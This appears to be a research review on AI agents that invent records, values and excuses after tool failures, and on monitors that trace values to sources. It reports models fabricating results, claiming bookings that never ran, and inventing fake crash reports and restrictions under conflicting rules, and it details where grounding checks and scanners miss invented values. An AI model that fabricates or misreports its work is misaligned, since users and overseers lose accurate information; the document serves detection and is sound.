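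Agents also often fail to notice data about the wrong person. Bhaskar Gurram, in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, intercepted each agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a valid but wrong one, such as another patient's record number. The tool then returned a correct result for the altered call. Gurram compared these runs with normal runs of the same tasks on seven commercial models. Among tasks that the agent solved in the normal run and where the altered call ran without an error, 186 of 277 ended in a wrong answer. It was rare for an agent to notice the mismatch and repeat the call. At the clinic, this fault would make the assistant read out a stranger's blood result as Ms Keller's.

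### Why the two fault studies seem to disagree

Truncation was nearly harmless in the single lookups and the worst fault in the longer tasks, but the two studies cut off different things. Sethi and colleagues used truncated payloads that stop before the requested value, so the model can detect that it has nothing to report. Kaynar and colleagues removed some rows and left others intact, so an agent can add up or compare the remaining rows as if they were complete.

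The risk therefore depends on whether the remaining data can pass for an answer. This also fits the results for single lookups, where fabrication was more common when a redacted or garbled value took the answer's place than when the payload had no data. A clinic that wanted to know its own risk would have to check what its lookup returns when it breaks, because a "truncated" log entry could appear whether or not the remaining data can pass for an answer.

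Under the deployment prompt, Sethi and colleagues found no dishonest answers in 172 single lookups that returned an explicit error. In the longer tasks, however, agents fabricated data after about 15% of timeouts and permission denials.

One likely reason is that the longer tasks give an agent other sources to try. In a single lookup, no other source holds the value, so after an error the model can only report the failure or invent an answer. An agent with a folder of other files can keep working, and it may choose the wrong file, misread a column or fill a gap with a guess. For example, if the laboratory link returns an error, the assistant might turn to an old referral letter that mentions a haemoglobin of 13.2 g/dL. If it reports that figure as the latest result, its answer is false even though the tool reported the fault clearly.

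The models also differ. DeepSeek-V4 never fabricated after the denial in the payload test, which matches the zero rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in a third of runs. Grading widens the difference in rates too, because Kaynar and colleagues count arithmetic errors as fabrication, while Sethi and colleagues ask for no arithmetic. Neither study was designed to separate these causes. Until someone runs the same models on both kinds of task, it is reasonable to expect clear error messages to prevent most fabrication in simple lookups but only some in longer tasks.

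### Results from calls that never ran

Gurram also measured how often agents report a tool's result when no tool has run. He tested 13 models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. He counted a run as fabricated if the agent received no tool output but its answer claimed a result or a completed action. For example, a run would count if an assistant told a patient that her appointment was booked but had never reached the clinic's calendar.

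GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B never invented data. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 38.5% of runs, and Hermes 3, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, in 42.5%. Eight of the other nine models did so in between 6.5% and 18% of runs. These figures are lower bounds, because Gurram's simple rule for finding invented data missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge identified.

Much of this behaviour depends on the harness, which dropped any call that the model wrote together with its answer. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this harness, but in 93.5% with native function calling, an interface that handles tool calls separately from prose. If the harness stopped generation as soon as the model had written a call, many of these fabrications would probably disappear.

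The models also contributed, since they behaved very differently in the same harness. GPT-4o made a tool call in all 50 of its runs. GPT-4o-mini made no call in 120 of its 200 runs, but claimed a result in only 29 of those. GPT-4.1-mini made no call in 30 runs and claimed a result in 28 of them. The harness can prevent a call from running, but the model still writes the claim that it succeeded. Gurram's comparison for Qwen2.5-14B measured how often the model called tools but not how often it fabricated, so it is unknown how much fabrication a better interface would remove.

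The simulated tools do not seem to cause the fabrication. In a separate trial, Gurram ran four OpenAI models on the same 80 tasks with simulated tools and again with real ones, including web search and a program that runs code. The models fabricated data in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Forms with no room for "no data"

Software often asks a model to fill in a form with named fields so that another program can read the result. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested what happens when the model has nothing to put in a required field.

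Usman showed 13 models a social media post with 12,400 likes and a reply count, but without the text of any reply, and asked how people were reacting. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 1 of 40 attempts when asked to answer in prose, and in all 40 when asked to fill in a form that required a mood from a fixed list, several themes and a typical comment. It invented nothing when every field also accepted an answer such as "insufficient evidence".

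Ten of the 13 models invented a reaction every time the fields were required. For most of them, the form can explain only part of this, because the nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had already invented reactions in 65% to 100% of their prose answers. GPT-5.5 provides by far the clearest evidence that the form itself led to invented reactions.

A second test is closer to the clinic's records. Usman gave four of the models 20 customer support tickets for telephone calls that nobody had transcribed. The form required the customer's mood, the main complaints and a representative quotation. The mood had to be chosen from a list, and GPT-5.5 entered a definite mood for all 20 customers. On one high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts, it reported that the customer was frustrated. The quotation field accepted any text, and there GPT-5.5 wrote each time that no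 quotation was available.

By the same reasoning, a compulsory number field for Ms Keller's haemoglobin would be riskier than a text field where the assistant could write "not available". This extension is plausible but untested, because Usman's tests did not cover medical values or identifiers. They also involved no tools, because the model received the incomplete document directly.

The rate at which Anthropic's models invent data for one kind of record may not hold for another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented the public's reaction to a post in 90% of runs with required fields, but it invented nothing about the customers, because it refused to fill in the form for any of the 20 tickets. When Usman supplied transcripts, all four models completed every required field correctly, so the refusals were a response to the missing evidence.

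### Rules that rule out the truth

An agent's instructions can also rule out every honest reply. The clinic might tell its assistant always to resolve staff requests, never to mention technical problems and never to refer anyone elsewhere. Each rule has a sensible purpose, but if the lookup returns nothing, the assistant cannot follow all three and tell the truth.

*Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) uses the term "constraint-evasive fabrication" for cases where an agent that cannot satisfy all its rules invents an outside obstacle and presents it as fact. The researchers, who work at J.P. Morgan, became interested after a test of a banking agent built on GPT-4o. A user who had failed to get information out of the agent threatened that its connection would die. The agent replied three times with what looked like a software crash report, including memory addresses,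 although no such error had occurred. When the user then offered a one-time password, the agent immediately resumed normal service.

In a controlled experiment, Rodríguez and colleagues gave GPT-4o the role of a bank employee and a set of permitted steps that did not include opening the customer's billing record. A second language model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers tightened the employee's instructions from level 0 to level 8, ruling out one kind of honest reply after another.

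The researchers counted no invented obstacles in 420 turns from level 0 to level 4. At the lower levels, GPT-4o revealed data from its prompt, admitted to being an AI or suggested another department. At level 4, it began to cite nonexistent "audit restrictions". They did not count this, but it is an unfaithful refusal as Sethi and colleagues use the term.

Level 5 removed the billing data from the prompt and added a check for dropping the assigned role. GPT-4o then told the customer about a delayed hand-off between the customer record system and a billing module, though its prompt had described only a screen with a loading symbol. Across eight 60-turn sessions at levels 5 and 7, invented obstacles appeared in six sessions and 85 of the 480 turns. They began between the 11th and the 32nd turn, and two sessions under the same conditions contained none, so a short test could easily miss the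 behaviour.

GPT-4o did not always stop inventing data when it received correct data. In six trials, the researchers added the customer's real balance partway through the conversation. GPT-4o used the balance properly in the one trial where it had not yet invented anything. After one invented excuse, it acknowledged the balance but still claimed to have system problems. In the four trials with two or more invented excuses, it ignored the balance completely. Each condition had only one trial, so this is only a hint. If the pattern holds, fixing the clinic's lookup partway through a conversation might not get the assistant to answer honestly again.

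From level 2 onward, the prompts encourage the behaviour that Rodríguez and colleagues call spontaneous. Level 2 permits the agent to offer plausible explanations, level 3 hints at strategies of this kind, and each later level builds on the previous ones. At level 7 the prompt also contains fragments of error messages, which GPT-4o completed with details such as a 30-second timeout. The study covers one older model under heavy pressure, in conversations longer than most customers would tolerate.

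Still, the bank's compliance agent offers some support for the explanation. It was the only one of five roles in which GPT-4o invented no obstacle at level 5. Its formal manner let it say truthfully that it was not authorised to comment, and the researchers think this gave it an honest way to decline that the other roles lacked.

GPT-4o mostly invented excuses in these sessions, and it did not invent the customer's balance. The tests are therefore better evidence about unfaithful refusals than about made-up account numbers. In the tests by Sethi and colleagues, where the prompt let the model admit a failure, less than 2% of answers were unfaithful refusals.

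### Reports from deployed products

People have found invented records in everyday products. Investor.bg retells a 2026 Wall Street Journal report about Chad Olson, a Minneapolis man whose Gemini assistant reported a family gathering in his calendar. He did not remember it and asked for a summary of his recent emails. Gemini described several from a woman named Priscilla, who wanted him to buy rum and whisky, and a request for chocolate bars from someone named Shirley. He knew neither of them. When he asked which account the messages came from, Gemini gave an address that was not his.

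Olson thought this was a leak of another person's emails and tried to report it. Google investigated and told the newspaper that the account was inactive and that the senders did not exist. Google could determine this because, unlike Olson, it had access to the accounts.

Two other people in the same report had trouble with Anthropic's Claude. Vidya Narayanan, who co-founded a company that makes AI agents, asked it to summarise a long conversation in a document, and it named the author as "Vidya Plainfield". Vanessa Culver asked it to add keywords to her CV, and it also changed her university, deleted her master's degree and altered the dates of several jobs. Culver had supplied the correct details, so a missing payload cannot explain these changes.

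Companies' own support agents can also make things up. The New York Times' *A.I. Is Getting More Powerful, but Its Hallucinations Are Getting Worse* (2025) describes a support bot for Cursor, a programming tool, that told customers they could no longer use Cursor on more than one computer. Some cancelled their accounts before the chief executive explained that no such policy existed. The false policy resembles the invented restrictions in the banking tests, though nobody has shown that conflicting rules caused it.

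Individual users describe similar problems with email. In a forum thread titled *Gemini fabricating information*, a user checked a Gemini report against the original messages and found invented details. In SlashGear's *I Tried Gemini For My Email. Here's Why I Don't Trust It*, the reviewer asked Gemini about his most recent parcel and got information about shipments from the previous year, although his inbox contained more than two dozen emails from the courier. Those shipments were real, so the error looks more like the outdated payloads in the laboratory tests than like invention.

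These accounts show that deployed assistants invent records, but they seldom show why, because none includes a log of tool calls and payloads. Gemini may have received an empty result when it searched Olson's email, or it may never have searched. The assistants' own explanations do not establish the cause. In The Times of Israel's *Seeking information, finding hallucination and fabrication*, a journalist describes how Gemini admitted to inventing a headline, explained the error, promised not to repeat it and then invented more.

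Anecdotes also cannot show how common the problem is, because people report only the errors they notice and nobody knows how many similar requests went well. Olson noticed because he didn't recognize the names. If Gemini had invented a message from his dentist, he might have believed it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) suggests that AI tools may now make fewer errors, but that the remaining ones are more convincing and so easier to miss. If so, the number of complaints could fall faster than the number of fabrications.

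None of these studies or news reports gives a rate for invented passwords, account numbers or patient identifiers in products that people use. The laboratory studies estimate how often a few models, tested on a few prompts, answer dishonestly after a particular failure, but calculating a rate for a product would also require knowing how often each failure occurs in it. The clinic could estimate its own rate by recording what its lookup returns and comparing a random sample of the assistant's answers with those records.

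## How can a monitor trace a value to its source?

A monitor that reads the agent's answer can run a grounding check, which compares each value in the answer with the evidence record. The check works well for long identifiers, which almost never match the record by accident. It is much weaker for short numbers, real values attached to the wrong person, and answers based on incomplete data.

### The traceability rule

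A grounding check requires every value to have a source. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) defines this rule precisely for tool-call arguments. The benchmark tests voice agents for airline customer service, healthcare staff services and IT support, and a language model grades how faithful each agent was to its sources. Under the grading instructions, an argument is fabricated if it "cannot be traced to any user statement or prior tool result", even if the call happens to return correct results.

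The instructions also define what counts as a source. An agent may reuse an identifier from an earlier lookup, convert a date to another format, add up items on a bill, or replace "Chicago O'Hare" with the airport code ORD. It may not fill in a missing value with "UNKNOWN", pad a confirmation number to the right length, or take a value from elsewhere in the conversation and use it where it doesn't apply. The judge prompt in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) contains a shorter, equivalent rule.

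The rule applies to prose with little change. Bogavelli and colleagues have a separate category for facts and numbers that an agent gives the user but that don't appear in any tool response, user message, instruction or other context. They exempt general knowledge, such as usual check-in times. The clinic would need this exemption too. If the assistant adds that normal haemoglobin for an adult woman starts at about 12 g/dL, no payload supports the figure, but it is textbook knowledge rather than data about a particular patient. A monitor for sensitive data can therefore apply the rule only to values that the answer links to a specific person, account or organisation.

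A monitor should be more careful about accepting user messages as sources for values in prose than in tool calls. The receptionist's request for record 2207 is a sufficient source for a lookup's argument. But suppose she asks, "Is her number KX-730441-8?", the lookup returns nothing, and the assistant replies, "Yes, her number is KX-730441-8." The number traces to the receptionist's message, but that message is evidence only of what she said, so the monitor should look elsewhere for evidence that the number is correct.

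### The check, step by step

The procedure below combines parts of several published checks. To give every step something to do, suppose the lookup for record 2207 now returns part of Ms Keller's file:

```
{"record": 2207, "name": "Maria Keller",
 "identity_number": null,
 "haemoglobin_g_per_l": {"2026-03-02": 132,
                         "2026-09-14": 108}}
```

The assistant replies: "Record 2207 is for Maria Keller, whose identity number is KX-730441-8. Her haemoglobin has fallen by 2.4 g/dL since March and is now 13.2 g/dL."

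1. Extract typed values. The monitor finds a record number (2207), an identity number (KX-730441-8), a change in haemoglobin (2.4 g/dL) and a current haemoglobin reading (13.2 g/dL). It stores each one with the person, field, date and unit that the sentence gives it.
2. Normalise formats. It strips the hyphens from the identity number and converts the blood values to the payload's unit, which gives 24 g/L and 132 g/L.
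3. Search the evidence record. The payload contains 2207 and 132, but neither 24 nor the identity number.
4. Try permitted computations on whatever is missing. Subtracting 108 from 132 gives 24. No permitted computation gives an identity number.
5. Check the person and field. The record number is Ms Keller's, and so are both readings behind the subtraction. The 132 is also hers, but it dates from March, and the September reading is 108.
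6. Label each value.

| Value in the answer | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Record 2207 | Supported | The payload gives it for Ms Keller |
| Fall of 2.4 g/dL | Computed | 132 − 108 = 24 g/L |
| Current reading of 13.2 g/dL | Contradicted | The latest reading is 10.8 g/dL |
| Identity number KX-730441-8 | Unsupported | The payload has no identity number |

A monitor that stopped after the search would have accepted the wrong current reading and rejected the correct subtraction. The wrong reading matters because the true one, 10.8 g/dL, suggests anaemia.

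In the original example, the payload is empty, so the identity number and the blood result would both be unsupported. The honest reply, "The lookup returned no data", would pass because it contains no value to check.

To define the labels more exactly, let a claim be a pair (v, b), where v is the value and b is its binding, meaning the person, field, date and unit it belongs to. The evidence record R is a set of such pairs, and F is a set of permitted computations.

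- A claim is supported if R contains a matching value with the same binding b.
- It is computed if a computation in F, applied to entries with suitable bindings, gives v.
- It is contradicted if R contains, or F gives, a different value for b.
- Otherwise it is unsupported.

Under these definitions, a value that the record holds only for another patient does not support a claim about Ms Keller.

### Details that decide whether it works

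Extraction is easy to get wrong. *AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026) presents a check, written entirely in ordinary code, for testing agents before release. It recognises an identifier as capital letters, a hyphen and digits, and a quantity as a whole number of at least two digits. On the clinic's answer, these patterns would drop the last digit of KX-730441 and shorten 13.2 to 13. The check then accepts any value that occurs anywhere in the combined text of the tool results, so "13" would match inside "132".

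Gupta tested the whole framework on 55 invented cases. The grounding check caught all ten faults meant for it, five of which were made-up identifiers, quotations or quantities. It took about 2.5 microseconds per case, which shows that such checks take almost no time to run. The test doesn't measure the detection rate for a live agent, because the same person wrote the rules and the cases. For prose that fixed patterns handle badly, *VeriGraph* (2026) uses a language model to split an answer into single claims and extract their numbers, then looks for evidence containing the same numbers.

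How closely two values must agree depends on their type. For a number v stated to d decimal places, a natural rule is to accept a source value u if |u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ, so 13.2 matches anything from 13.15 to 13.25. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) allows a difference of 0.5% when it compares figures with reference answers, after standardizing Indian and Western digit grouping, negative numbers and units. That tolerance is reasonable for a revenue figure, but for a six-digit identifier such as 730441 it would accept more than 7,000 other numbers, so identifiers need exact equality.

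Small errors are hard to catch even with a more sophisticated check. *FinGround* (2026) describes a system that verifies financial claims with a trained model. The system caught 71.4% of 50 false values that were within 5% of the truth. Tolerance thresholds caught 89% of these errors but raised the false-alarm rate by 8.3 percentage points.

The monitor also has to exclude the agent's own writing from the evidence record. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked numbers in research papers written by AI agents. Their program had been treating the agent's finished paper as evidence for the numbers in that same paper, so they had to exclude it. At the clinic, an invented identity number could come back in a document tool's payload, such as "Letter created for KX-730441-8", as well as through saved notes. A well-designed monitor would record where each value first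 appeared and treat it as unsupported if that was in the agent's text.

### The cascade of Kaynar and colleagues

Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor around a simpler grounding check and measured its effect on the longer tasks described earlier. When the agent submits a final answer, the monitor can apply four checks:

1. Grounding. Code extracts the headline values and rejects the answer if none of them appears in any tool output.
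2. Restating. If the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result, then checks again.
3. Recomputing. If the task asks for a sum, average or count, code works it out from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects an answer that differs. This runs before the grounding check can reject anything, since a correct total may appear in no tool output.
4. Drift. A language model examines the remaining answers and rejects those that address a materially different question from the one the user asked.

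After a rejection, the agent receives advice on what to correct and may revise its answer once, which limits the damage from a false alarm. An earlier version asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated, but it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones, so the researchers used code for the main checks.

| Version | Fabricated | Fabricated, partial data only | Correct | Honest failure |
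|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 17.3% | 38.3% | 45.6% | 37.1% |
| Full monitor | 10.8% | 32.1% | 56.3% | 33.0% |
| Without the drift check | 13.4% | 40.7% | 54.7% | 31.9% |

The full monitor removed more than a third of the fabrications and also produced more correct answers. The results varied by model. Llama 3.1 8B's rate of correct answers rose from 19% to 39%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell by 5.7 percentage points as its fabrication rate fell by 6.9.

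The final checks are not solely responsible for the results. Once an error has appeared in a run, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also reviews every step and can tell the agent to stop repeating a futile call or try another source. It made an average of 6.4 calls per run, compared with the agent's 11 steps. Kaynar and colleagues call the version in the last row "code-only", but the only difference they describe is the missing drift check, so that version probably kept the supervising model. None of the results isolates the effect of grounding alone.

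The monitor barely helped when the data was partial. One reason is that it acts only after an error, and a truncated payload is marked as a success. The monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data.

The other reason is that the source itself can be wrong, which would remain a problem even if the monitor checked every answer. The agent that reported revenue of $32,000 did so because a faulty tool had returned half the rows. The check that recomputes the total uses those same rows, so it also gets $32,000 and approves the answer. The grading instructions in *ParaAgent* (2026) state explicitly that an agent can faithfully report a tool result that is wrong or incomplete.

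Each version had 324 partial-data runs, so chance could easily explain the rise from 38.3% to 40.7% without the drift check, and could conceivably explain the fall to 32.1%.

To catch this kind of error, a monitor needs evidence about whether the data is complete. It could treat phrases such as "across all rows", "latest" and "lowest this year" as claims that need support. If the clinic's lookup returned a count of twelve results for Ms Keller but only six of the results themselves, code could detect the gap. Without a count from the tool or a second source, comparing the text with the payload can't reveal missing rows.

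### One true value can cover an invented one

The grounding stage rejects an answer only when none of its headline values appears in the tool outputs, so a single real headline value lets the whole answer pass. If the assistant correctly reports a haemoglobin of 108 g/L and adds an invented identity number, the answer passes because the haemoglobin value appears in the tool outputs. Kaynar and colleagues do not report how many fabrications went undetected this way.

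The lenient rule does prevent false alarms. Suppose each honest value has a probability q of looking unsupported, perhaps because the agent rounded it or wrote it in words, and an answer contains m values. If these mistakes are independent, the two possible rules wrongly reject an honest answer with these probabilities:

- Reject if no value matches: qᵐ
- Reject if any value fails to match: 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

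With q = 5% and m = 4, the lenient rule almost never rejects an honest answer, while the strict rule rejects 18.5% of them.

The clinic could apply the strict rule only to identifiers and secrets. An agent normally copies these exactly, so genuine ones should rarely fail to match. The clinic could label each reading or total individually instead of rejecting the whole answer over one mismatch.

### Matches by chance

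An invented value can also pass by chance if the record contains the same value. If the record holds K different values of some type and the model picks at random from N possible ones, the probability of a match is K/N.

If the record contains 200 of the 900 possible three-digit numbers, an invented three-digit number has a 200/900 chance of matching one of them, or about 22%. If the record contains 200 different nine-digit identifiers, the chance is 200/900,000,000, or about 2 in 10 million.

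| Kind of value | Possible values | Chance of a match with 200 in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit reading | 900 | 22% |
| Date in the past ten years | About 3,650 | 5.5% |
| Six-digit record number | 900,000 | 0.02% |
| Nine-digit identifier | 900 million | 0.00002% |
| Random key of 20 letters and digits | More than 10³¹ | Effectively zero |

The lenient rule makes chance matches more damaging because one match is enough to save the whole answer from rejection. If an answer contains five invented three-digit numbers, the probability that at least one matches is 1 − (700/900)⁵, or about 72%.

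These figures assume that the model is equally likely to pick any possible value. Real and invented blood results both cluster around normal readings, which would make a match more likely. Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured chance matches directly by shifting numbers from agents' papers by seven units in the last decimal place. Of these altered values, 88% still matched something in the agent's files, which were often very large.

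Searching for digits inside longer strings produces more false matches. A hundred random nine-digit record numbers contain 700 runs of three consecutive digits, so an invented three-digit number would match one of them about half the time. Unrestricted arithmetic also produces false matches. Fifty three-digit numbers form 1,225 pairs, whose sums and differences cover most three-digit numbers. A monitor should therefore allow only a few specific computations, such as converting a unit or subtracting two readings of the same test.

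Exact matching works for account numbers, patient and identity numbers, full phone numbers, email addresses and randomly generated keys. For ages, scores, prices and blood readings, the monitor also needs to check what each value is bound to. Exact matching alone is useless for results such as "positive" and "negative", because both words may appear in almost any medical file.

### Right value, wrong person

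A match on a long identifier is strong evidence that the agent copied it from the record, but it doesn't show that the identifier belongs to Ms Keller. If the payload lists several patients, the agent can copy the number from the wrong row, and an exact search will still find a match.

Errors of this kind seem to be common. Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 211 numerical results in papers by AI research agents and found 53 without proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For example, an agent might report a standard deviation as an average, or credit a new method with the old one's score. A search for the value anywhere in the files accepted 50 of the 53.

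*NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in answers about company filings. When asked how many shares of Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022, GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which it had copied correctly from the filing. But that was the holding of one firm in the group, and the whole group held 2,854,645 shares.

The researchers judge separately whether a number matches its source and whether its binding is right. They define a binding as an entity, a concept, a period, a unit and a scope. At the clinic, these would be the patient, the test, the date, the unit, and whether the figure is a single reading or an aggregate such as a yearly average.

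Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed the value check on 95% to 99% of the claims that the researchers could score. Of the claims that failed any check, 68% to 82% had a correctly copied or calculated number with the wrong binding. These shares are partly due to the scoring, which counts correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs as a binding error. They are still 54% to 72% after excluding claims that failed only because such a result differed from the reference answer. Zhu and colleagues had reference answers, which a deployed monitor does not have.

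Alfaqeeh and colleagues offer a method that needs no reference answers. It compares the words around a number in the text with the words that label each matching entry in the files. If C is the set of words around the claim and E is the set of words labelling the entry, the score is:

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The program then repeats the search with ten decoys, which are nearby values that differ only in their last digits. It certifies the original number if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's score. Of the 85 results it certified, 78 (92%) were right. The word score was the most useful for separating real support from misplaced values, while the decoys mainly guarded against coincidence. With the word score alone, the program certified 18.9% of deliberately wrong values, and adding the decoys cut this to 1.3%.

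This method would be risky for patient data without an extra check. Suppose the assistant writes that Ms Keller's latest haemoglobin was 13.2, and the only 13.2 in the payload belongs to another patient, Anna Brandt. If C is {Keller, latest, haemoglobin} and E is {patient, Brandt, haemoglobin}, they share one word out of five, so s = 1/(√5 × √3), or about 0.26. That is above the threshold, so if no decoy matched an equally good entry, the program would certify Ms Brandt's result as Ms Keller's. For personal data, the monitor should require the name or record number to match, however many other words do.

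A monitor can trace a value to its source when the payload is structured, because each value comes with a path such as patient, test and date. A monitor that flattens the payload into plain text before searching loses these paths. Gupta acknowledges that a match in the flattened text may concern another entity.

Sometimes the payload contains no patient name, as in Gurram's experiment with altered arguments, where the lookup silently fetched a different person's record. The monitor then has to compare the record number in the tool call with the one the receptionist gave. An output monitor therefore benefits from access to the tool calls as well as the text.

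### Honest values that look unsupported

A grounding check can also flag values that the agent did not fabricate. Logging software may shorten a long payload, or a system may drop early messages to save space, so the monitor cannot see a source that the agent had. A correct value can also come from training. If the assistant gives the local hospital's correct phone number from memory, the check will label it unsupported, a false alarm that the traceability rule permits.

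Even with a complete record, a cautious check misses many values that have a source. The program that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built certified only about a third of the numbers that had a proper source. People found a source for 61 of 95 results it did not certify in the first sample and 19 of 31 in the second. Often the program had either scored the right entry just below the threshold, because the sentence contained several numbers, or ranked an unrelated log line above it.

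"Unsupported" should therefore mean that the monitor found no source, and the monitor should not report it to users as proof of fabrication. At the clinic, the monitor could withhold the identity number and prompt the assistant for its source. If the assistant cannot identify an entry in the record, the receptionist can look up the number herself.

### Attaching the source from the start

Much of this difficulty comes from reconstructing a source after the agent has written its answer. Several recent designs make the agent or its tools supply the source along with the value. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording the whole chain, from where a tool call's arguments came from to how its output is later used.

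In *TRACER* (2026), the agent links each sentence of its answer to a tool call and a passage from that call's result, and states how the sentence relates to the passage, for instance as a quotation. A checker can then look at the cited result instead of searching everything. The passage must occur in that result, so an agent risks detection if it invents a source.

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) leaves verification to the software that displays the answer. The model writes each number as a token linked to a structured claim. The display software compares the two under a stated policy, such as exact equality or rounding, and marks the number as verified only if they agree. All other numbers appear unmarked. At the clinic, KX-730441-8 would still reach the screen, but without the mark that real identity numbers carry. This would protect the receptionist only if she noticed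 the missing mark.

A monitor also needs a record of the payloads that doesn't depend on the model's account of them. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a system in which the software that runs the tools signs a receipt for every call and extracts key facts from the result, such as names, counts and prices. A monitor can then detect when the model claims five results but the receipt records three, or when the model cites a call that never happened and so has no receipt.

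The gene-insertion design tools in *PEN-STACK* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) return each value with its origin and uncertainty, and return an explicit "known-unknown" when a question is outside their scope. In 40 design tasks, three models with no tools and a simple prompt fabricated between 97.1% and 100% of the 240 quantities they needed. With the tools, none of the three fabricated any, but the smallest model obtained only 27% of the quantities through the tools, compared with 81% and 84% for the larger models.

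Ali and colleagues count a quantity as fabricated when no tool call produced it. Their result therefore concerns only where a number came from, and a number from a tool can still be wrong or not be the one the user asked for. If the clinic's lookup returned only six of Ms Keller's twelve readings, the receptionist would see the lowest of the six marked as verified, with a valid source and receipt, even if one of the missing readings was lower.

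## What can pattern and validity tests add for secrets and identifiers?

A grounding check can show that KX-730441-8 appears nowhere in the evidence record, but not whether the number belongs to anyone. Security teams use tools that search text for passwords, keys and identity numbers, and an output monitor can use the same methods to find such strings in an answer. A failed validity test can prove that a number is not genuine. However, developers built these tools to catch leaks of real data, and some of the tools' usual rules make them ignore invented data.

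### How leak scanners work

A secret scanner searches code, logs or messages for passwords and keys. A personal-data recogniser searches for details such as names, addresses and identity numbers. Both usually combine several tests, which affect invented values differently.

| Test | How it works | Effect on an invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Known format | Searches for a fixed prefix, length or layout, such as keys that begin with "sk-" | Flags it if the model has imitated the format |
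| Context | Searches for neighbouring words, such as "password=" | Flags it if those words are present |
| Entropy | Measures how varied the characters are | Depends on the string's length and alphabet |
| Checksum | Tests whether the digits obey an arithmetic rule | Discards most random numbers |
| Exact-match list | Compares the string with known real values | Misses it, except by coincidence |
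| Live verification | Tries the key on the service that would have issued it | Discards it, because it doesn't work |

Passwords are the hardest to find because almost any string can be one. GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, added a language model to its scanner to detect passwords, which it said are difficult to find with custom patterns. At launch, the detector searched stored code but not developers' discussions about it, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning detects generic passwords with AI (public beta)* (2024). An agent's reply resembles those discussions more than it resembles code.

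*Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the rules and measured accuracy of a detector for agents. The detector gives a language model some text and a list of sensitive categories, many of which have a rule. For example, an access token may begin with "sk-", a bank account number has 16 to 19 digits, and a credit card number must pass a checksum. The researchers tested four models on text from simulated attacks, with and without the list. They measured precision, the share of flagged strings that were sensitive, and recall, the share of sensitive strings that the model flagged.

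| Model | Precision without the list | Precision with it | Recall without the list | Recall with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 42.6% | 72.5% | 72.1% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.7% | 62.5% | 85.3% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.0% | 71.4% | 39.7% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 36.4% | 60.3% | 57.4% | 51.5% |

The list removed many false alarms, but with it even the best model missed about 41% of the sensitive strings. These figures cover file paths, network addresses and shell commands as well as secrets and identifiers, so a detector for identity numbers alone could do much better. Even so, a monitor probably should not rely on a general-purpose model to find every value that needs a source. The clinic knows the exact format of its identity numbers and could find them with a few lines of code.

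### What entropy measures

Secret scanners use entropy to find keys that have no recognisable prefix. If p₁, p₂, … are the shares of a string made up by each of its different characters, Shannon's formula gives the entropy in bits per character:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A string of one repeated letter has an entropy of 0. Entropy is highest when all characters are equally common, so it cannot exceed log₂ of the number of possible characters. Hexadecimal text, which many systems use for keys, has only 16 symbols (0 to 9 and a to f), so its limit is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The limit for a string of digits is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

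A string's length also limits its entropy. A string of n characters contains at most n different ones, so its entropy cannot exceed log₂ n, and only a string of 17 or more characters can score above 4.0.

Cai and colleagues define a high-entropy secret as one that scores above 4.0. Applied literally, this rule can never flag a purely hexadecimal key, however long or random, and it would miss most of the strings in the next table. Two of those strings are from the clinic, and the rest are from *Vibe Password Generation*, a study by the security company Irregular of passwords and keys that language models made up.

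| String | Characters | Bits per character | Above 4.0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `KX-730441-8` | 11 | 3.10 | No |
| `haemoglobin` | 11 | 3.28 | No |
| `P0stgr3s!S3cur3#2024` | 20 | 3.68 | No |
| `4f8a9c2e1b7d3f6a0e5c8b9d` | 24 | 3.92 | No |
| `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` | 16 | 4.00 | No |
| `vQ7!mZ2#pL9@tR5$wX8^` | 20 | 4.32 | Yes |
| `sk-metrics-4f8a9c2e1b7d3f6a0e5c8b9d` | 35 | 4.40 | Yes |

The hexadecimal string is the second half of the key in the last row. A scanner that measures the whole key flags the key, but one that strips the prefix first does not. Lowering the threshold would not help with identity numbers, because the ordinary word "haemoglobin" scores higher than the invented number and would be flagged too.

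Cai and colleagues' system would probably still catch some of these strings. Its rules also cover prefixes and plaintext passwords, and the language model that reads them probably estimates entropy instead of calculating it.

### Passwords that models make up

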